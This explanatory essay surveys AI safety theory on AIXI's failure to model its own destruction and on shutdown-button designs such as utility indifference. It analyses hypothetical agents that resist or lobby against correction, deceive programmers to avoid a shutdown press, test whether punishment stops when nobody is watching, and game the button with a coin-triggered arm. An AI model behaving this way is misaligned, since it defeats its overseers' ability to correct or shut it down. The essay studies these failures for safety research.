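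Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict when the programmers will press the punishment button, rather than what is dangerous. The programmers press it when they notice a danger. If AIXI meets a hazard that they don't understand, it may correctly predict that nobody will press the button, and go ahead. Making AIXI better at prediction wouldn't fix this. The rules about vases in Armstrong's example had the same weakness.

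Another objection is that the punishments are small and brief, whereas death costs the agent everything it would have earned afterwards. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and expects 0.5 points of reward per step. It has no idea that a fall would end this, and it gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that rewards at the bottom of a cliff are 1 point per step. Staying is worth 500 points. Jumping is worth

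$$0.99 \times 500 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 505,$$

so AIXI jumps. Xia suggests making the punishments increase towards the edge, so that AIXI infers a terrible one at the bottom. She briefly considers an infinite punishment and drops the idea, because an agent that allows for infinite stakes can be ruled by absurdly unlikely threats.

Bensinger thinks the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did. Most cases may not require that much. In the example, any expected punishment above 5 points is enough. But it would have to exceed 250 points if AIXI assigned a 50% probability to finding riches at the bottom of the cliff, and the designers don't know what AIXI will come to believe is there.

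The remaining objection is that the punishment depends on someone delivering it. AIXI would notice that hands move towards the button just before each punishment. It would suspect that there is no punishment without the hands, and it would have a reason to test this when nobody was around. It would walk towards the edge, receive no punishment, and no longer be deterred. Bensinger describes the plan as a gamble that people can trick an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would not come.

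An automatic punishment would avoid some of this. Hutter imagines AIXI in control of a humanoid robot, with a reward that combines the teachers' approval with the robot's battery level and the condition of its body parts. That reward would fall when a joint cracked, whether or not anyone was watching, and it would respond to some damage that the programmers had not foreseen. It would not help with a fall that does no damage until the robot lands. (AIXI might also tamper with the sensors that report the damage, which is a problem with its objective.)

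### Changing what AIXI expects after death

Other patches edit AIXI's expectations directly. Xia first suggests that AIXI may not need these patches, because its simplest form ignores any reward after a fixed number of steps, which she argues is as good as expecting to die then. But the programmers set that number in advance, and a falling anvil could destroy AIXI sooner.

She next proposes deleting every program in which good rewards continue after a reliable sign of imminent death. The programmers could easily delete programs by date, but that would be useless. To delete them by signs of death, they would have to specify every sequence of camera images that AIXI might see just before it died, which is the same problem as listing forbidden plans.

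Another idea is to start AIXI's life in a simulated hell. If it remembered terrible experiences from before it had a body, it might expect them to return once the body was gone, and so protect the body. Bensinger doubts that the false belief would affect only how AIXI treats its body. A world with a hell may differ from ours in many other ways, and AIXI would draw conclusions about those too. Xia replies that AIXI would test such conclusions and reject the false ones. But the patch only works if hell is too frightening to test. If AIXI investigates anyway, it may conclude that people once put it in an unpleasant simulation, and it would learn nothing from that about the danger of anvils.

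This worry has some mathematical support. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language in which AIXI measures length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, AIXI might repeat one action forever because it expects every alternative to be disastrous, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief. A designer who builds in a useful fear has to make sure that it doesn't have this effect.

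Xia's last patch is a special symbol for death. AIXI's programs output 0s and 1s, and she adds a 2, which only more 2s can follow. Alternatively, the programs could halt. Neither version requires a false belief. Bensinger objects that AIXI would never strongly expect the new symbol. Suppose one program fits everything AIXI has seen and continues in the same way, while another fits equally well but ends when the anvil lands. If the ending takes 20 extra bits to specify, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The two programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so nothing AIXI perceives before then can change this ratio.

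Xia objects that a good predictor given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then zeros forever, although it has not yet seen a zero. Bensinger answers that AIXI's rewards before the cliff would have risen and fallen many times rather than declining steadily, and every run of bad rewards would eventually have ended. He compares AIXI to a person who has been burned and cut while trying to make toast, but who does not conclude that one more attempt will end the universe.

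### The case that AIXI would learn

A commenter who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reported that Hutter thought it would not matter in practice. On this view, an AIXI with a camera would watch itself act, as you can see your own hand when you write, and would build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its choices. One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on *The Problem with AIXI* thought that such a model would be good enough for AIXI to reason about modifying itself, and that the dialogue's arguments might apply only to an AIXI far more intelligent than people.

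Another of the three questioned whether AIXI needs a concept of death, since it can represent an endless blank observation with the worst possible reward, which is equivalent for choosing actions. The same researcher argued that AIXI can represent damage too. Suppose a blow at step 718 makes the left arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the right one. An environment in which this happens is computable, so it is already among AIXI's programs.

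It is still unclear whether AIXI would give such programs enough weight. Bensinger's argument about extra bits assumes that death requires a special rule, which may be false. Suppose the leading program simulates the physical world and reads AIXI's percepts from the wire behind the camera. When the anvil crushes the camera, the wire stops carrying a signal. The program predicts this with the same physics it uses for everything else, and would need extra bits to make the pictures continue. Similarly, "damage to this body lowers reward" is shorter than a list of fires, acids and sharks with an exception for anvils, so a preference for simple programs ought to favour the general rule, which covers new dangers.

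Bensinger replies that for every program with a realistic view of AIXI's death, there are simpler ones that match it on everything so far and then predict something else. He argues for this but does not prove it, and the dead wire suggests that it is not always true. A program can still be wrong about where to read the percepts. One program may read them at the camera and another at a backup server across town. The two make the same predictions until the anvil falls, so AIXI might take a risk because it expects to carry on at the server.

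Some experience could help AIXI predict the effects of its own destruction. One commenter imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities and shares data among them. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that city. After a few such losses, it could reasonably expect that losing every machine would leave it unable to observe or act anywhere. An agent with a single body wouldn't have these earlier losses to learn from.

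### Pain

Bensinger argues that a better design exists because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. One parent replied that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago by that kind of mistake if adults had not watched them. Small children have no clear idea of death either. They survive partly because adults supervise them, which resembles Xia's button, and partly because they feel pain.

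Pain is a patch that discourages injury in infants and animals that have no beliefs about mortality, without giving them such beliefs. Children born with a rare inability to feel pain often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, even though they can see the damage and adults warn them about it. Many learn to check their bodies for injuries as they grow up, so knowledge can replace some of what pain does. Knowledge also protects people from dangers that don't hurt. For example, people install carbon monoxide alarms because they believe the gas can kill them, which it can do painlessly.

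A robot could have something similar, such as heat and pressure sensors that lower its reward as it approaches a fire. This is a better patch than a supervisor with a button because it works when the robot is alone, but it is harder to get right. Pain evolved over a very long time, as vast numbers of animals died and the survivors passed on settings that suited the usual dangers. The designers of a single expensive robot can't rely on many fatal mistakes, although they could make some of them in simulation. Hutter left open whether AIXI could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in, and the human case suggests that it would need at least some.

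### Death as the end of percepts

In the dialogue, AIXI cannot represent death without a modification such as halting programs. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replied that the standard version already considers histories that end. Some programs produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. AIXI cannot remove them in advance, because no general method can tell which programs will do this. One of the anonymous researchers made the same point and estimated the initial probability of dying at step $t$ as about $2^{-K(t)}$. By this estimate, AIXI initially assigns a higher probability to dying at step 1,000,000 than at a typical step nearby, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description.

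Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned this idea into a definition. If a program may fail to produce a next percept, the probabilities that it gives to the possible percepts add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall,

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a),$$

as the probability that the agent dies after taking action $a$. This fits the way AIXI works. Its policy turns histories that end in a percept into actions, so if no percept comes, there is no further action.

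They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of exactly 0 forever. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change which policy is best, which it would not do in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that can either receive 0.6 points per step for ten steps or die immediately will choose to live, because living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If every reward is reduced by 1, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

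Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards are between 0 and 1 and some other action has positive value. If rewards are negative, they prove that the agent seeks death whenever it can. Designers can prevent this switch from avoiding death to seeking it by adding an explicit state for death and choosing its reward.

This matters for Xia's punishments. If supervisors punish AIXI by withholding part of a positive reward, death remains the worst outcome. If they use negative rewards so often that AIXI expects a negative total, the lessons make death attractive, and AIXI would have a reason to jump if it expected the fall to kill it.

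AIXI does not know its true environment, and what it learns about death is strange. Suppose one program gives it a 10% chance of dying at every step, and another makes the same predictions about percepts but without the risk. Each step that AIXI survives is stronger evidence for the safe program. After 20 steps the weight of the risky program relative to the safe one has fallen to

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

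of what it was. The only event that could favour the risky program is AIXI's death, and AIXI cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the probability of dying on its actual path goes to zero, however dangerous the path is.

A lesson that carries a real chance of killing AIXI is bad schooling, because AIXI learns from surviving it that the chance was smaller than it had thought. Lessons that cause visible damage without risking death do not have this effect.

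The result covers only the actions that AIXI takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about whether the jump is fatal, so it keeps whatever belief about the jump it started with. Wyeth is therefore right that AIXI can represent death and may sometimes expect it. Bensinger is right that experience won't reliably produce that expectation, but he goes too far in concluding that AIXI can't believe it will die.

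Martin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward range might serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and the designers would not have to specify a sign of danger that the agent might learn to avoid. The researchers call the idea tentative and note that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, since it may not choose a safe way to die. The tripwire also depends on the agent believing that the means of death available to it will work, and the paper's results show that AIXI may lose that belief about risks it has survived.

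### Which objections depend on AIXI's view of itself

The objections can be sorted by whether they would still apply if the agent correctly believed that it was a physical machine and nothing else changed. Without experience, it could still walk off the first cliff it met, and its programmers still couldn't warn it about dangers they had not thought of. Any learner that can make irreversible mistakes, including a toddler, faces these difficulties, and the usual remedies are built-in caution, supervision and information from others.

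The same agent would still learn, correctly, that punishment stops when the supervisor leaves, but this would matter much less because the agent would expect the fall itself to end its rewards. Brief punishments would also no longer have to stand in for permanent loss. When AIXI fails here, it does so because it gives too little weight to hypotheses it already has. A good upbringing or different weights might correct that, but nobody has shown that either would do so reliably.

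The part of the problem that does come from AIXI's view of itself concerns damage and upgrades to its reasoning, which is why Bensinger warns against focusing too much on the anvil. Suppose a fault erases half of AIXI's memory while percepts and rewards continue as before. AIXI can represent the result only as a body that has stopped obeying it, because its plans assume that it will always choose as well as it does now. This is hard to correct through schooling, since the fault may erase the lesson.

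Upgrades raise the same problem for AIXItl, which could make better choices with a larger computer. Xia proposes rewarding it for changes that look like improvements. AIXItl would then learn which changes its supervisors like, and the supervisors would have to recognize a good upgrade without much help from the agent. To judge an upgrade for itself, AIXItl would need a model in which the computer produces its choices.

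## AIXI: small changes to how it models itself

Sensors, punishments and schooling do not change AIXI's formula. Cole Wyeth has looked for small changes to the formula that would let AIXI learn how damage affects it. Other researchers have rebuilt its world model so that the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else.

### Recomputing past choices

Hutter and Wyeth disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would drop the anvil, until they noticed that they were using different definitions. AIXI's formula determines what it does after a history only if AIXI could have produced that history itself. Interference with its hardware produces histories that contain an action AIXI would never have chosen, so the formula does not determine what it does next.

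By the usual convention, AIXI treats its recorded actions as given and plans the best actions it can from that point. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. An AIXI robot would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

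Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is off-policy AIXI, which Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI". It keeps its record of percepts but ignores its record of actions. At every step it works out again, from the beginning, what it would have chosen. If $\pi(h)$ is the action that AIXI chooses after history $h$, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 a^*_2 e_2 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

and off-policy AIXI chooses $a^*_t$ whatever its record contains.

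Suppose a magnet near the chip turns the choice "right" into "left". Ordinary AIXI finds "left" in its record, sees that its arm moved left, and notices nothing odd. Off-policy AIXI works out that it chose "right" and sees that the arm moved left. To this agent, the magnet's effect is a regularity of the world, like a sticky button on the controller. (The anonymous researcher who said that AIXI can represent a blow that swaps its arms was assuming a record of this kind, which contains what AIXI chose.)

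Wyeth proved an equivalence that makes this precise. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $f$ be a rule for the interference, which gives the probability that each chosen action turns into some other action. Let $\mu_f$ be the environment with the interference built in: it takes the chosen action, alters it according to $f$, passes the result to $\mu$ and returns the percept. Writing $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities that result when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$, the theorem is

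$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}, e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}, e_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability that off-policy AIXI receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$ while something tampers with its choices, summed over all the altered actions $a'$ it might take. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts when the controller is faulty but nothing tampers with its choices. The two are equal because off-policy AIXI chooses $a^*$ at every step in either case, and $f$ then alters that choice in the same way. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected reward is the same too.

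If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is one of the environments that AIXI already considers. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI deals with such interference optimally. "Optimally" here means according to AIXI's own beliefs, so AIXI will make the same mistakes about tampering that it makes about ordinary dangers.

### From a weak current to the anvil

To connect the theorem to the anvil problem, which it does not directly cover, Wyeth imagines engineers who tamper harmlessly with the agent's hardware before giving it powerful actuators. The agent must be able to see its own movements, for example in a mirror, and must already know something about physics.

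Suppose the engineers apply a weak current to the chip on 10 steps out of 100, and the arm goes the wrong way on those 10 steps only. One program treats the failures as random, with a 10% chance at each step. It gives this exact pattern a probability of

$$0.1^{10} \times 0.9^{90} \approx 2^{-47}.$$

Another program derives the failures from the current, using the physics it applies to everything else, and gives the pattern a probability of 1. Even if this program is 30 bits longer, it ends up with about $2^{17}$, or 130,000, times the weight of the first.

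The same physics predicts that a crushed chip will send no signals. The agent therefore expects that after the anvil lands, its body will never again do what it chooses and its reward may be 0 forever, so it leaves the anvil alone. It can reach this conclusion without believing that its choices come from the chip.

The step from currents to anvils relies on a guess about which programs are short, and Wyeth has not proved it. The agent has recovered from every disturbance so far, so its experience also fits the rule "interference always wears off". The agent would probably favor the physical explanation if it had a detailed model of the chip, but a few experiments on a young agent might not be enough.

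Christiano argued that AIXI would learn enough physics to discover that the computer determines its actions. It would then conclude that its choices have no effect and become erratic, because only very strange hypotheses would leave it any influence. Wyeth replies that AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, whereas the agent computes $a^*$ with certainty. The hypothesis "the arm does what I choose" therefore predicts better as long as nothing interferes, and it rightly loses weight when something does.

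Wyeth does not think that the change solves every problem with AIXI's view of itself, and mentions several that remain:

- A real machine would only approximate the best actions. If it got a faster computer, it might recompute its old choices, find better ones, and take the difference for interference. It could then conclude that more computing power prevents interference, and seek more. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen.
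- The agent learns about its hardware only when something disturbs its performance. Seeing that computers exist might never lead it to suspect that it is one.
- It seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one is a particular observer in the world.

The theorem also covers only the world's influence on the agent's choices. Nate Soares, lead author on *Corrigibility*, invented a game in which the agent's computation affects the world. An agent may take one prize from a box, or all ten if it first reverses a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not handle this because it doesn't model its thinking as happening in hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would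 learn which ones are followed by heat. That works if the agent plays several times but doesn't help much on the first try.

Off-policy AIXI is a patch that leaves the original defect in place, since the agent still cannot model its choices as depending on its hardware. It is a better patch than a supervisor with a button, because the agent has its own reasons to protect the chip and gains nothing by bypassing the change. But the agent treats every alteration of its choices as a fault in the controller, including alterations that its operators make on purpose. If those reduce its reward, it has a reason to prevent them.

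### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct change is to stop treating actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied such an agent, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that produce all of it. People had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before.

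To judge an action, joint AIXI asks what percept would come next in a sequence that contains the action. The weight of a program $\nu$ becomes

$$w_\nu(h,a) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h,a),$$

where $\nu(h,a)$ is the probability that the program gave to the whole history, including the agent's own past actions and the action it is now considering. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts count. Joint AIXI can therefore treat its own behaviour as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

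Joint AIXI is probably still too complex for any of the programs it considers to represent, so none of its hypotheses describes the true world, in which joint AIXI chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Under this assumption, joint AIXI can fail in a trivially simple world. Suppose the only percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that copies the agent's last action. AIXI gives the copying program some fixed weight, say $2^{-10}$, so the probability it assigns to a run of correct copies never falls below about one in a thousand, however long the run. This lower bound limits its total prediction error. Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI has no such bound, since for some sequences of actions the probability it assigns to the correct copies shrinks to zero.

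Wyeth and Hutter also show that normalization, a standard correction, helps. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalization divides each probability by their sum. The agent's predictions then become correct in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. They think it unlikely that something similar holds when the environment is partly random, but the question is still open.

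Together, the two results show that joint AIXI goes wrong in the copying world because it keeps expecting no percept at all, which is how Martin and colleagues define death. It was not expecting the wrong percept, since normalization leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong percepts unchanged. Normalization removes the expectation of no percept everywhere, even where it would be justified, so designers who wanted the normalized agent to avoid death would have to add an explicit state for it.

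The positive result is stronger for holding even when an adversary chooses the actions. The failure is less worrying because joint AIXI normally chooses its own actions, and may never choose the ones that mislead it. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in that case. Joint AIXI tries to repair AIXI by dropping the assumption that actions come from outside the world, but none of its hypotheses includes the agent that is using them.

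### Reflective oracles

To fill that gap, some of the programs an agent considers must be able to describe the agent itself. Simply adding more powerful programs doesn't work, because an agent that reasons about them becomes more powerful too. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where the machine may use the same oracle.

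This invites a version of the liar paradox. A machine could query the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, making either answer wrong. The definition of the oracle avoids this by allowing either answer, chosen at random, when the true probability is exactly the threshold $p$. Here the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and both answers are allowed. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

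If AIXI and the programs it considers all have access to the oracle, some of those programs can model worlds that contain AIXI. The real situation is then among the agent's hypotheses, a property called a "grain of truth". *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, used this to study several such agents together. If the agents explore by occasionally picking one hypothesis at random and acting on it, they eventually settle into approximately the best responses to one another. A program could approximate at least one reflective oracle by revising its answers indefinitely.

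Even with an oracle, the agent needs unlimited computation, so the theory is of little use for understanding an agent that improves itself by getting a faster computer. There are also many consistent oracles and no obvious reason to prefer one. When a machine runs forever without an answer, the oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, without regard to which programs are simpler. An oracle changes what the agent can believe, but this is only part of a repair, because the agent must still plan as if those beliefs were about itself.

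### Doubting one's own future choices

Ordinary AIXI plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy. It looks for the best next action and uses its past actions to predict its later ones. With enough experience of the radioactive rooms, an agent like this could predict that it would behave badly inside them, and so stay out.

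Self-doubt can make an agent miss a better outcome. Wyeth gives the example of an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes it will swim, so it jumps. Self-AIXI jumps only if it gives itself more than a 50% chance of swimming. If it starts with less confidence, it stays on the island and never learns that it would have swum.

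Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI if it meets a technical condition that roughly rules out such cases, and they conjectured that reasonable sets of hypotheses would meet it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For any fixed number of steps that an agent plans ahead, they constructed a computable environment and a choice of programming language for measuring simplicity that together keep the agent from ever reaching the best policy. A designer therefore can't prevent both AIXI's misplaced trust in itself in the radioactive room and Self-AIXI's misplaced distrust of itself on the shore just by choosing how far ahead the agent plans.

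Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it does not fix the problem on its own. Wyeth combines Self-AIXI's one-step planning with joint prediction and a reflective oracle, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. With the oracle, the joint and separate beliefs differ only by a constant factor, so either agent can learn roughly the same beliefs as the other.

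Self-reflective AIXI needs no special treatment for interference, because it predicts its actual actions rather than its intended ones. Wyeth shows that the agent judges its options correctly in the long run if the interference always leaves every action some minimum chance of happening. This condition is awkward for the anvil problem, because dropping the anvil may be one of the actions that must keep some chance of happening. Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent does as well as AIXI if it trusts itself enough, but later found an error and marked the theorem as broken.

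### One program for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, worked out the most complete version of this approach in November 2025. Their agents consider whole "universes", programs that produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. The researchers prove that such agents can have a grain of truth, using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

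The new device answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as whether it gives the next bit being 1 a probability above $p$. It does not arbitrarily distribute the probability of computations that never end, which keeps it closer to AIXI's original preference for simple programs. But an agent can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can't plan over an infinite future, and all agents that use the device must start with the same prior. Wyeth, who was not involved in the work, wrote in the forum thread *embedded universal predictive intelligence* that the work had substantially advanced the theory. A member of the team replied that they had reached some of Wyeth's results independently.

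The paper is mainly about how agents deal with one another. In its central example, two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that models itself as separate from the world betrays its copy, while an embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, and cooperate.

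Meulemans and colleagues have less to offer on the anvil problem. Their formal requirements for a good theory leave out the case in which the environment modifies the agent's policy. However, their universes can represent the agent's destruction. A universe may stop before it produces the agent's next action, whereas AIXI can represent only a missing percept. They also suggest a special symbol for the possibility that everything, including the agent, ceases to exist.

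An agent that can represent this may still not learn it. Treating actions as evidence can even make a bad starting belief harder to correct. An embedded agent may believe that departing from its habits is a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards, and so never depart from them. Random exploration would eventually expose the mistake, but it could also destroy the agent.

This repairs AIXI's view of itself, at least for an ideal agent, which can correctly believe that one process produces both its choices and the rest of the world. But no physical computer can run such an agent, and a practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth on which the proofs depend. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open the problem of upgrades, or how an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals.

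### Whether to start from AIXI

Wyeth first claimed that a set of replies to critics rebutted nearly every criticism of AIXI. Wyeth later called that claim a drastic overstatement, and now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. The work on joint AIXI shows why the formal details matter. The critics were right that joint prediction causes trouble, but the trouble depends on how the actions arise, and normalization removes part of it.

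Wyeth still expects that a fairly small modification could deal with most of AIXI's problems as a physical agent, and points out that people managed for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies. *Embedded Agency* uses AIXI mainly as a contrast. It suggests that we understand how an agent outside the world works, and seeks the same understanding of an agent inside it, which in its view existing theories do not provide. It treats AIXI as only one example, because most of the best theories of rational agency also place the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than that environment.

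Much of the disagreement is about that last requirement. Reflective oracles show that AIXI's mathematics can accommodate an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. But they assume unlimited computation, so they don't help if being embedded also means being smaller than the world and having to economize on thought. Wyeth now agrees with the critics on this point and no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computing power. Wyeth adds that the critics are asking for a great deal, since a complete theory of an efficient embedded agent would come close to a blueprint for superintelligence.

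## Shutdown buttons and compensating bonuses

An agent built to make paperclips has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. The same is true of an agent given the wrong goal. Suppose programmers meant to give an agent the utility function $U^*$ but gave it $U$. Telling the agent about the mistake doesn't help, because it judges the proposed correction by $U$, and an agent that maximizes $U^*$ will usually score lower on $U$.

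Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that a shutdown routine in the code is enough for a simple agent, but not for one that can edit its own code. If such an agent still scores outcomes by the number of paperclips, it has a reason to delete the routine. The designers therefore have to write the button into the utility function, so that the agent prefers to shut down once someone presses it.

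### A fixed payoff for shutting down

Soares and colleagues studied this in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally it takes an action $a_2$. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, which may be wrong, and another, $U_S$, which scores how well the agent shuts down. They want to combine the two into a single function $U$ that meets five requirements:

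1. After a press, $U$ rewards shutting down.
2. $U$ gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. $U$ rewards building other agents, or successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction, which makes it a small test case for other forms. They did not expect anyone to install this button in a real machine. Even so, their model assumes that $U_S$ is given, and it would be hard to write. For example, an agent in charge of a building site could stop its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep working for days to take down what it had built.

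The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed amount $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10 points and leaves a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 1 point of work, the agent could deceive the programmers and cut that chance to 10%, or alarm them and raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary work:}&\quad 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c\\ \text{deceiving:}&\quad 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c\\ \text{alarming:}&\quad 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.\end{aligned}$$

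The agent deceives the programmers if $c$ is below 7.75 and alarms them if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist whenever such actions are available. Between the two values, the agent leaves the button alone only because it loses a point for interfering. If that penalty falls to a tenth of a point, the safe range shrinks to 9.775–10.025. A more capable agent can probably find ways to interfere that carry smaller penalties.

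If the payoff for being shut down is too high, an agent that can reach the button shuts itself down immediately, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes as fairly safe but not very useful. An agent that can't reach the button may do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers will press it.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates this problem in a car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. People gradually turn against petrol cars and after six steps press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can lobby them to press sooner or later, which reduces its output by one car in ten, and it lobbies for delay. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press, the agent still lobbied for delay at 1.5 points and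 lobbied for an earlier press at 2.5. Of the values tested, only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying.

The designers would have to find the correct size for the bonus before they started the agent, and it would not stay correct. An agent that begins with no preference about the button might win a lottery, for example, and would then have more to lose from a shutdown.

### How the compensating bonus works

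Stuart Armstrong proposed having the agent compute the balance itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, called utility indifference, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does. The correction $f(a_1)$ depends on the agent's first action. To derive it, write

$$v_N(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1], \qquad v_S(a_1) = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

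for what the agent can expect in each case. The agent has nothing to gain from either case if $v_N(a_1) = v_S(a_1) + f(a_1)$, so

$$f(a_1) = v_N(a_1) - v_S(a_1).$$

The first term is a bonus equal to the reward the agent would have expected without a button press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the reward the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

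This definition isn't circular, even though $v_S$ depends on the agent's final action, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. By the time the agent chooses its final action, $f(a_1)$ is a constant, and adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which option is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes the action that is best under $U_S$, which is to shut down.

Now let $p$ be the probability of a press after action $a_1$. The expected score of that action is

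$$E[U; a_1] = (1-p)\,v_N(a_1) + p\,\bigl(v_S(a_1) + f(a_1)\bigr) = v_N(a_1).$$

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability $p$, so the agent will not give up any utility to change it. In the earlier example, ordinary work now scores 10, while deceiving the programmers and alarming them each score 9.

Utility indifference is a patch because it leaves the flawed $U_N$ in place. It goes further than the penalties that Soares and colleagues compared to a cooling element in a toaster, because it is meant to remove the agent's reason for interfering. But the agent then maximizes $v_N$, its expected score given that nobody presses the button. It therefore plans as if the button will never be used, which causes two failures.

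### Unstoppable machinery and a biased coin

Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores shutdown commands completes the job and scores 100 under $U_N$. Adding a stop function takes a little extra time and reduces the score to 99.9. If the programmers press the button, machinery that keeps running scores −1,000 under $U_S$, and machinery that stops scores 0.

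| | Ignores shutdown | Obeys shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a press, $v_N$ | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown score, $v_S$ | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction, $f = v_N - v_S$ | 1,100 | 99.9 |
| Total after a press, $v_S + f$ | 100 | 99.9 |

The agent leaves out the stop function. The correction $f$ subtracts $v_S$, so every point of damage after a press adds a point to the bonus, which compensates the agent in full for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent saves by leaving the function out and however large the damage. For the same reason, an agent that rewrites its own code may drop its shutdown behaviour because keeping it is slightly inconvenient.

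The other failure involves a coin. Under $U_N$ the agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can simply watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, so

$$v_N(\text{watch}) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so

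$$v_N(\text{arm}) = 1 \times 10 = 10.$$

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but when it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects a bonus of 10, which is the amount it expects when the button isn't pressed. The agent would build the arm even if it lost 4 points by doing so.

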